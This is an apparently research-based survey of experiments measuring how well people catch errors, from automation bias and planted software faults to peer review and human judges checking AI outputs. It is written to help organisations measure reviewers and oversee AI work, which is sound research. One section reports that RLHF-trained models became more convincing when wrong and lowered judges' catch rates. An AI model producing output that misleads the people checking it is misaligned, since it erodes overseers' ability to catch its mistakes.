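People in the search experiments worked without an automated aid. Such an aid gives people another reason not to look. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that people expect to be right. Automation bias covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice.

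Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the switching one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks, as engineers who review code normally do.

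In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared responses to the same events with and without an aid. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and reported their position. Half had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

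| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (no instruction given) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised total performance by five events but made people much worse at catching the events where they were needed. Yet the students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI system may therefore reveal little about how closely they check it.

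In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested possible remedies. Neither kind of error fell when people had a second crew member, were told they must verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Explaining both kinds of error in advance cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. People can double-check an instruction once they know it may be wrong, but when the aid gives no alert, they don't know where to look. A code reviewer whose automated checker reports no faults has the same problem.

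Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is consistent with that last conclusion, but shows that the right training can reduce one of the two types of error that automation bias causes.

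### Wrong AI suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, then a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

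| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got fewer than half of the cases right. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the most experienced group had only five members, so its exact score is uncertain. The radiologists saw the suggestions throughout, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions they would have got right alone.

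A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 with AI, 0.47 without).

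The results for healthy women are harder to explain by trust in the AI. On 14 normal cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, the readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. If they had followed the AI, it would have risen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in one such case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone and only two with the AI. Readers flagged less in both groups of cases, which suggests that they may have required stronger evidence in the second round than in the first. Because the round with AI always came second, the experiment cannot show whether the AI caused all of the change.

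A similar problem affects the most encouraging result about explanations. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap of the areas behind its recommendation. The experimenters had altered 30% of the recommendations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and in about 17% with them. But by the time they saw the heatmaps, they had already worked with a system that was often wrong and may have learned to doubt it.

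In a 2025 study described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. As in Skitka's first experiment, an aid can improve overall accuracy even while people catch fewer of its mistakes.

### From students to professionals

Researchers disagree about how far results from experiments on students apply to skilled workers. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that low prevalence was a general cause of high miss rates. Early studies gave mixed results on whether rarity changed how well radiologists detected abnormalities or only how readily they reported them. Students also have less at stake, since nobody is harmed if they miss a gun in a picture.

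However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted the criterion. The hospital study found a large effect among radiologists at work, and the mammography experiments found that years of experience did not protect readers from wrong suggestions. These effects therefore seem to run in the same direction in professionals, but their size is much less certain because it depends on feedback, competing tasks and, in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience.

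Extending these findings from images to code is a larger step, because a reviewer of code has to work out what a program does, and a fault may not be visible in any one place. None of the experiments described here tested that kind of work.

### Consequences for measuring reviewers

A test in which half the items contain errors will usually overstate the share of errors that the same people catch in ordinary work, as the hospital study showed. Making errors rarer has little effect on d′ on average, but to predict how many errors will escape, the organisation also needs to know the criterion that reviewers use in their normal queue.

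Seeding errors in the normal queue can change that criterion. Suppose 1% of changes contain a natural fault and the organisation plants ten more faults in every 1,000 changes. Prevalence roughly doubles, and engineers who adjusted to it as in the first table would catch 62% of faults instead of 49%. The measured catch rate would then be too high for the queue without seeding. With one planted fault per 1,000 changes, the catch rate would rise only to about 51%, but the organisation would need 50,000 reviewed changes to collect results on 50 planted faults. Seeding can also distort the mix of faults, because planting an ultra-rare kind of fault often enough to measure how often engineers catch it makes it less rare.

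Telling reviewers immediately whether they caught a seeded error may change their behaviour. They could flag more items after being told about misses, and fewer if they are constantly told that items are sound. Two rounds with different feedback are therefore hard to compare, even if the errors are identical.

The conditions of the test matter as much as its items. In the 1993 experiment, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear and did not appear at all when people had nothing else to do. A ten-minute test with no other tasks would have missed it. If reviewers normally work with an AI aid, the test must also include items where the aid is wrong or gives no suggestion. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists at every level of experience would have scored almost equally well if all the suggestions had been right.

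Individual scores depend heavily on chance. *Errors in visual search* found that when targets are clearly visible, which ones people miss may be almost completely random. If every reviewer catches 80% of errors in the long run, about one in eight would catch six or fewer in a test of ten. Ten seeded errors per person are therefore too few to identify a weak reviewer, though the combined results of all reviewers may still be informative.

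A single session cannot show slow loss of skill. The laboratory participants worked for a few hours, or returned once or twice after some weeks, so the changes they showed were mostly in attention and willingness to flag errors. Studies that observe workplaces before and after automation can examine skill loss over months or years.

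## Planted defects in code and manuscripts

In the laboratory experiments, researchers placed every target themselves. Around 1972 Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed planting faults in working software in order to estimate how many natural faults people had missed. Software engineers call this method error seeding.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Suppose a manager plants 20 faults in a program. Reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 faults that nobody planted. They caught 75% of the planted faults. If they also caught 75% of the natural ones, the program started with about 40 natural faults, and 10 remain. In general,

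natural faults ≈ natural faults found × (faults planted ÷ planted faults found)

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* explains that this assumes the planted faults are representative of the natural ones. The table shows what happens if they are not. In every row the manager has the same data: 15 of the 20 planted faults were found, along with 30 natural ones.

| True catch rate for natural faults | Natural faults at the start | Natural faults remaining |
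|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |

Chance adds uncertainty even if the planted faults are perfectly realistic. A team that finds 15 of 20 planted faults could plausibly have a long-run catch rate between 53% and 89%, which puts the number of natural faults between 34 and 56. Simon Fraser University's page also quotes a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that people who plant faults may forget to remove them.

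A manager can still compare years using planted faults that are too easy to catch, provided the ratio between the catch rates for natural and planted faults stays the same. If reviewers catch natural faults at two-thirds of the rate for planted ones, a fall from 75% to 60% on planted faults means a fall from 50% to 40% on natural ones. But if a new AI agent makes subtler mistakes and the manager keeps planting the old kind, the measured rate can stay at 75% while reviewers miss a growing share of the agent's real mistakes.

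Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without any planting. Suppose Ana finds 24 faults and Ben finds 20, and 12 faults appear on both lists. Ana found 12 of Ben's 20, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all faults, her 24 imply a total of 40. Together they found 32, so 8 remain. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals:

total faults ≈ (Ana's faults × Ben's faults) ÷ faults on both lists

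The formula assumes independence, meaning that Ana is no more likely to find a fault if Ben found it. That assumption fails whenever some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 30 obvious faults, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 30 obscure ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Ana and Ben each find about 30 faults, with about 25 in common, so together they find about 35. The formula estimates a total of about 37, which implies that about 2 faults remain when there are actually about 25.

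Real errors also vary in how easy they are to spot. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 reports of clinical trials and listed the contradictions they noticed, and a senior scientist then checked the results. Of the 479 contradictions found, 299 were on only one reader's list, 78 were on two lists, and 69 were on all three. The senior scientist noticed the other 33. On average, each reader noticed about 221, or 46%. If every contradiction had been equally easy to spot and the three had read independently, no more than about 47 would have been on all three lists, instead of 69.

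Using an AI model as the second reviewer may not help, and running the same model twice is worse. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that AI agents found in whole code repositories with bugs that the maintainers had fixed. Within the same type of bug, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much, at the median, as with the maintainers' fixes. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of bugs from two such runs would therefore be much too low.

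### Experiments with code reviewers

Victor Basili and Richard Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987) reports an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for known faults in four small programs, either by reading the code or by testing it. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, while the students' results were mixed. The number of faults found also depended on the program, so an organisation that changes the program between rounds cannot compare the raw catch rates.

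Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference in how many they found probably came from how readily they flagged code as vulnerable.

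Developers may miss a vulnerability because they cannot recognise it or because they are not thinking about security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations. They asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. The change did not check the data users entered. In one version, this allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user inserts commands into a database query. In the other, a user could gain by entering a negative number.

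The researchers did not mention security until the review was over. They then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. A significant number of those who had missed it now found it, so they had already been able to recognise it. Sixty people, or 41% of all participants, still could not find it. Participants caught the textbook vulnerability much more easily than the negative number, even though both came from the same omission and had similar fixes.

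The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in the change to check whether people were making an effort. An organisation could do the same. If reviewers miss a subtle planted fault but find an easy one in the same change, they were at least reading it.

In a later experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues varied the instructions instead (*Less is More*, 2022). They divided 150 participants into four groups. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The other two received the security instruction plus a checklist, either a general one or a short one that the researchers had tailored to the faults in the change. Participants with the security instruction were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those without it. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

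Braz and colleagues review earlier evidence on checklists and find it mixed. In one study, students with a checklist found more problems than students without one and raised half as many false positives. Three other studies found no significant difference, though two of them tested people on written software requirements instead of code.

An eightfold difference from a single instruction is larger than most changes in skill a manager could hope to detect. If a company runs a security campaign between two rounds of testing, its reviewers may catch far more planted vulnerabilities without having learned anything new. For a fair comparison, the instructions therefore have to be worded the same way every year, and some of the planted faults have to be unrelated to the company's latest campaign.

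### Experiments with journal reviewers

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to checking AI-written research. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, or 25%. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none found more than five.

The experiment mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would improve detection, and neither did. One group received the paper in the usual way and did not know about the study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. That is reassuring for anyone who has to use declared tests, but knowing about a study of peer review is different from expecting planted errors. A reviewer who expects them may look harder, as Braz and colleagues' participants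 did after the warning.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The reviewers received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

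These figures rise slowly, but the reviewers may not have improved. Everyone received the papers in the same order, so the errors in the later papers may have been easier to catch. People also dropped out, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports between 418 and 522 reviewers for each paper. If the less careful ones left first, the average would have risen even if nobody improved. Giving different groups the papers in different orders would have separated improvement from difficulty, and comparing only the people who reviewed all three papers would have removed the effect of the dropouts.

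Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally skilled and careful, chance would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4, so they did differ in skill or effort, although chance could still account for half of the variance in their scores. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that across several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

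Not all the missed errors were minor. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers most often noticed that the allocation of patients to treatments was biased. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Those who recommended rejection may have done so because they saw the error, or they may have found it because they were already looking for reasons to reject.

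Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, found one trial that measured error detection. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers, and Cochrane had low confidence in even this difference. ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, reports that both trained groups in the *BMJ* trial found significantly more major errors soon after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, which may mean they had become more willing to object as well as better at finding errors. A company that retests its reviewers a week after a course will probably overestimate how much they have learned.

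Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference in the trials that Cochrane reviewed. But *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers with training and an online checklist tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process. Because they had both, the effect of the training cannot be separated from that of the tool. Checklists are also better suited to checking whether a paper reports a required detail than to noticing that its conclusions do not follow.

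### Mutation testing

Software testers have studied how realistic planted faults are for decades, because they use them to judge automated tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each altered program is called a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests detect indicates how thorough the tests are.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that starts below 10 and counts up in steps of one does the same thing whether it runs "while the number is below 10" or "until the number equals 10". A reviewer who approves such a mutant is right and should not be scored as missing a bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify all such mutants. The benchmark avoids the problem by keeping an injected bug only if the program's tests fail on it.

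*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared how easily tests detected mutants, natural faults and faults planted by hand. Mutants were similar to natural faults, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect. Later work has supported the use of mutants, and *FlyCatcher* (2026) cites a strong correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real errors.

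Mills's formula needs more than a correlation. A correlation means that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, but the two catch rates could still be very different. Reviewers also read the code rather than run it, so a mutant that fails only on rare inputs may pass most tests and still look plainly wrong to a reviewer. I would not expect a manager to learn much about reviewers from a result about tests.

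### Planted and natural faults in front of AI reviewers

The cleanest recent comparison of real and planted bugs used AI models rather than people as reviewers, and they read the code without running it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a circuit's specification and code in a hardware description language, and asked whether the code was correct. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug that an AI model had made when writing the code, and a version with a planted mutation.

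The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutations (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct code about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%), so a difference in caution does not explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible symbol, while an AI model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. If so, mutations may be a particularly poor substitute for the errors that reviewers of AI-written code need to catch.

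Someone who used the mutations to predict how many real errors escape would expect 9 when there were 28, even though the catch rates look close (98.2% for the mutations and 94.4% for the real errors).

Mahmud also found that a few mistakes in the answer key could badly distort the results. In six of the original 120 pairs of correct and faulty code, the supposedly faulty version had no logic error and failed its test because of quirks in the simulation. These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses before Mahmud removed them. Such mistakes distort results more when reviewers are good, because there are fewer genuine misses to outweigh the false ones.

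*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap, also for AI reviewers. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real bug-fix changes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct.

Very little of this gap can safely be attributed to the bugs being planted. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real changes. The answer key for the real changes was generated automatically from whatever each bug fix had removed or altered, so unrelated tidying could count as a bug that the model missed. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate benchmark of 50 real changes with a human-curated answer key. The scoring also seems flawed, because the paper reports that pooling two models' findings lowered the share of bugs found, which is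 impossible if the same rules apply throughout.

An organisation can avoid doubts about whether planted defects are realistic by testing reviewers on real bugs that were found later. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers this way, and the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. Managers who judge human reviewers by the quality of their comments could likewise overlook how many defects they miss.

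Known bugs are still a selected sample of all bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), another benchmark of known bugs, favours changes that come from mature, popular projects and have detailed written evidence. In *PROBE*, most of the AI agents' findings did not match bugs that maintainers had fixed, and a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of these unmatched findings as real. A test built from past fixes therefore measures how well reviewers find the kinds of bugs that people already tend to notice. Engineers who worked on the code may also remember the fix.

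The mix of errors is the main difficulty with manuscripts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 planted errors, spread evenly across categories. All the systems did poorly on omissions, such as a measure that a study had collected but left out of the paper. Suppose human reviewers catch 80% of false statements and 30% of omissions. They would catch 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but about 43% of natural errors if three-quarters of those were omissions. An organisation that reports the two rates separately can recalculate the total when the mix changes.

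In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent papers. They tested AI systems on these papers and used a clean copy of each to measure false alarms. For most systems, the detection rate rose from subtle errors to blatant ones. Grading errors by severity helps a measure stay useful for years, because reviewers who already catch every blatant error can still improve on the subtle ones. However, Zubeldia and colleagues caution that their categories may not match the errors that occur naturally in papers.

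### The missing comparison with people

There is much less evidence about human reviewers. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell real bugs from bugs that an AI system had generated. They were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They correctly labelled 45% of the synthetic bugs and wrongly called 35% of the real ones synthetic, which gives a d′ of only about 0.26. This is encouraging for blind tests, although engineers who know their own codebase might tell them apart more often. But the participants saw each bug together with its fix, so the study didn't test whether synthetic bugs are as hard to find as real ones. People can find two bugs equally believable and still miss one far more often.

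*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the bugs that contractors planted in AI-written code as harder for people to catch than natural ones, the opposite of Mahmud's result. However, the sample of natural bugs included only those that a person had already caught, which excluded the hardest. Andrews and colleagues' finding about hand-planted faults is consistent with OpenAI's, so the difficulty may depend on whether a person tries to hide a fault or a tool simply changes a symbol.

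For journal reviewers, the closest comparison between natural and planted errors comes from separate studies. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies in a set of trials, somewhat below the 25–33% for planted errors. The rates may be similar only by coincidence, because a missing detail in a report and a biased trial are different kinds of problem.

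None of these studies gave the same people planted and natural errors in otherwise identical material, as Mahmud did with AI models. Repeating that experiment with engineers would take fairly little preparation, since the matched circuits and their answer key are public. But if engineers caught 75% of the planted errors and 65% of the natural ones, a study would need roughly 330 reviews of each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

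## Experiments in which people judge AI outputs

Language models make plenty of errors, so an experimenter who wants to test reviewers on AI output may not have to plant any, as long as the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Most of the experiments in this section come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than the people checking it. The researchers mainly wanted better ways to train and supervise models, so some of the catch rates below are calculated from figures they reported for other purposes.

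### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked paid reviewers to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that another worker had deliberately made hard to detect, and that worker later judged whether the reviewers had found it. With no time limit, reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

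The help barely changed the share of criticisms that the summary's author considered valid (73% without help, 71% with it), but reviewers with help wrote more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The experiment had no summaries known to be flawless, so it cannot provide a false-alarm rate. Reviewers criticised 54% of ordinary model-written summaries without help and 78% with it, but nobody had established how many of those summaries were flawed. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater readiness to object.

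OpenAI's later study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used code instead of summaries. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each item. Other contractors inserted the bugs and described each one as they did so, and these descriptions served as the answer key. Critic models caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did alone. The researchers attributed this mainly to the human reviews being shorter, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

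Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than the critic did, but more than contractors working without a critic. The contractors working with the critic contributed mostly by removing its false alarms.

The researchers also tried a critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The rate was four times higher with the critic partly because it selected which answers people reviewed again, and partly because its criticisms showed them what to look for.

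### Questions beyond the judges' knowledge

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story and had a five-minute limit. Each task had five participants, but the results exclude one per task who did far better than the others without help. The answer keys came from existing question sets.

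| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 59% | 77% |

People using the model clearly did better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues described how participants cross-examined the model to expose its mistakes. However, participants learned the correct answer after each question, which reviewers at work rarely do. Even when participants' combined vote was at the top of the confidence scale, it was wrong on 19% of exam questions and 12% of story questions.

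In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and proposed a simpler explanation. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On exam questions, people who got the answer right had sent the model fewer messages on average than people who got it wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and the difference was larger in a replication. Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts are not conclusive evidence for this explanation.

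The scores fit this explanation well. Each question had four options, so people who scored 57% alone could have known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they kept the answers they knew and accepted the model's answer to every other question, they would score about 76% without catching any errors by examining the model's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues observed almost exactly that score. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the observed 77%. Participants there could check the model's quotations against the text, so they probably did some real checking.

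If people contribute only what they already know, they will contribute less as models learn the same facts. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The answer key came from textbooks and, for Lojban, a program that checks grammar. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on three and wrong on one. People spent about seven minutes per question and could chat with the model but not search the internet.

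Participants were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answer. In the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, they reached the right one 72 times, a catch rate of about 38%. Their overall score implies that they did not side with the model in about 18% of the cases where it was right. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.6.

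Even 38% overstates how well people did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked beforehand. People got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the right answer from what it told them, in only 40 cases.

Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other participants when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs confirming.

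Their second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and access to sources. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Subject experts had verified the correct answers. All the freelancers saw a model's answer and its reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%.

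Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second batch of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's reasoning, whether or not its conclusion was right.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen it. Seeing the model's answer may have moved people's scores closer to the model's own accuracy, raising the lowest scores and lowering the highest. Ten people are too few to show this, and they were not part of the randomised experiment.

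### The same judges and a changed model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) kept the judges and conditions the same and compared a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for human approval.

Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to questions about a long story. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The answer key for the story questions came from readers without a time limit, and the key for the programming problems came from an average of 34 tests per problem. The table converts the reported error rates into catch rates, using only questions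 that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model trained on ratings of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, model trained on general user preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

The catch rate fell by 18 to 24 points because the wrong outputs had become more convincing. The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort does not explain the drop. The judges did not know which version had produced an output, so they could not have deliberately held the two versions to different standards.

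Correct outputs may also have become more convincing, in which case d′ fell by less than the catch rates suggest, but Wen and colleagues' main measures did not include false alarms. The models were also small, even for 2024. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead of seeming correct, it misled judges far less often, so the result depends on what the training rewards. Still, the experiment shows that a change to the AI system alone can lower a catch rate.

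### Students and professionals checking AI work

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) gave the same people both natural and injected bugs in AI-written code. They studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland, who had a week to complete an assignment. Students described a task to an AI model, which wrote the code, and hidden tests then checked it. If the code failed, students received it unchanged, but if it passed, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. The instructions included a warning that the model was likely to make mistakes.

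When the first code a student received for a task was faulty, the student's next step fixed 90% of injected bugs but 51% of natural ones. Students who edited the code themselves typically changed 4 characters for an injected bug and 24 for a natural one.

These are repair rates rather than catch rates, because the system showed students which test the code had failed. The study also has no false-alarm rate. A study of detection would have to hide the test results and sometimes give students correct code.

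Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge that planting alone does not explain the gap between 90% and 51% either. Injected bugs were always in otherwise correct programs, whereas natural failures often meant that the student had described the task badly. The mix of tasks also differed. In the exercise that the fewest students solved, 93% of first responses had natural bugs, compared with only a third in the exercise that the most students solved. A company that tests engineers only with bugs injected into correct code would leave out errors that begin with a misunderstood request.

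*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with injected problems. Developers given a review written by ChatGPT considered most of its points valid, but they found significantly more problems only in the low-severity category. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which summarises this research, the AI reviews redirected developers' attention without saving time or increasing their confidence. With so few reviews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious problems.

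In law, the evidence consists of errors that reached the courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that cited fabricated sources, and the number grew each year. This growth does not show that lawyers are checking less carefully, because it could come entirely from wider use of AI, and court records leave out the false citations that lawyers removed before filing.

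Liu and colleagues also tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A lawyer using it would still have to judge each warning, and the experiment did not measure how well lawyers do this.

Experts sometimes use AI to decide what counts as an error. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms of published papers, including some written by AI models. One scientist used Anthropic's Claude Code to check a criticism made by a Claude model. Another accepted a criticism but admitted not reading all the code it concerned. An answer key built from such judgments can repeat the AI's mistakes, so a reviewer who disagrees with the key may be right.

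### Higher catch rates and shared misses

Like the aid in Skitka's aircraft simulation, AI assistance can raise a team's catch rate while making people worse at finding the errors that the tool misses. Suppose engineers catch 60% of faults alone and a tool catches 80%. If they miss faults independently of each other, only 8% escape both (40% of 20%), and the team catches 92%. If the engineers stop looking wherever the tool reports nothing, the team catches at most 80%. That is up to 20 points more than the engineers catch alone, but they now find none of the faults that the tool misses.

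Saunders and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here for the benefit, since reviewers caught far more flaws with help. The results for OpenAI's later critics look more like the second case, because a person working with the critic caught no more bugs than the critic alone. The contractors started from a review the critic had already filled in, and they often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

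A list of things to check can have the same weakness. In Recchia and colleagues' study, experts judged only about 40% of the model's suggested research questions likely to lead people in a useful direction. Participants in the first batch who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%), though the difference disappeared in the second batch.

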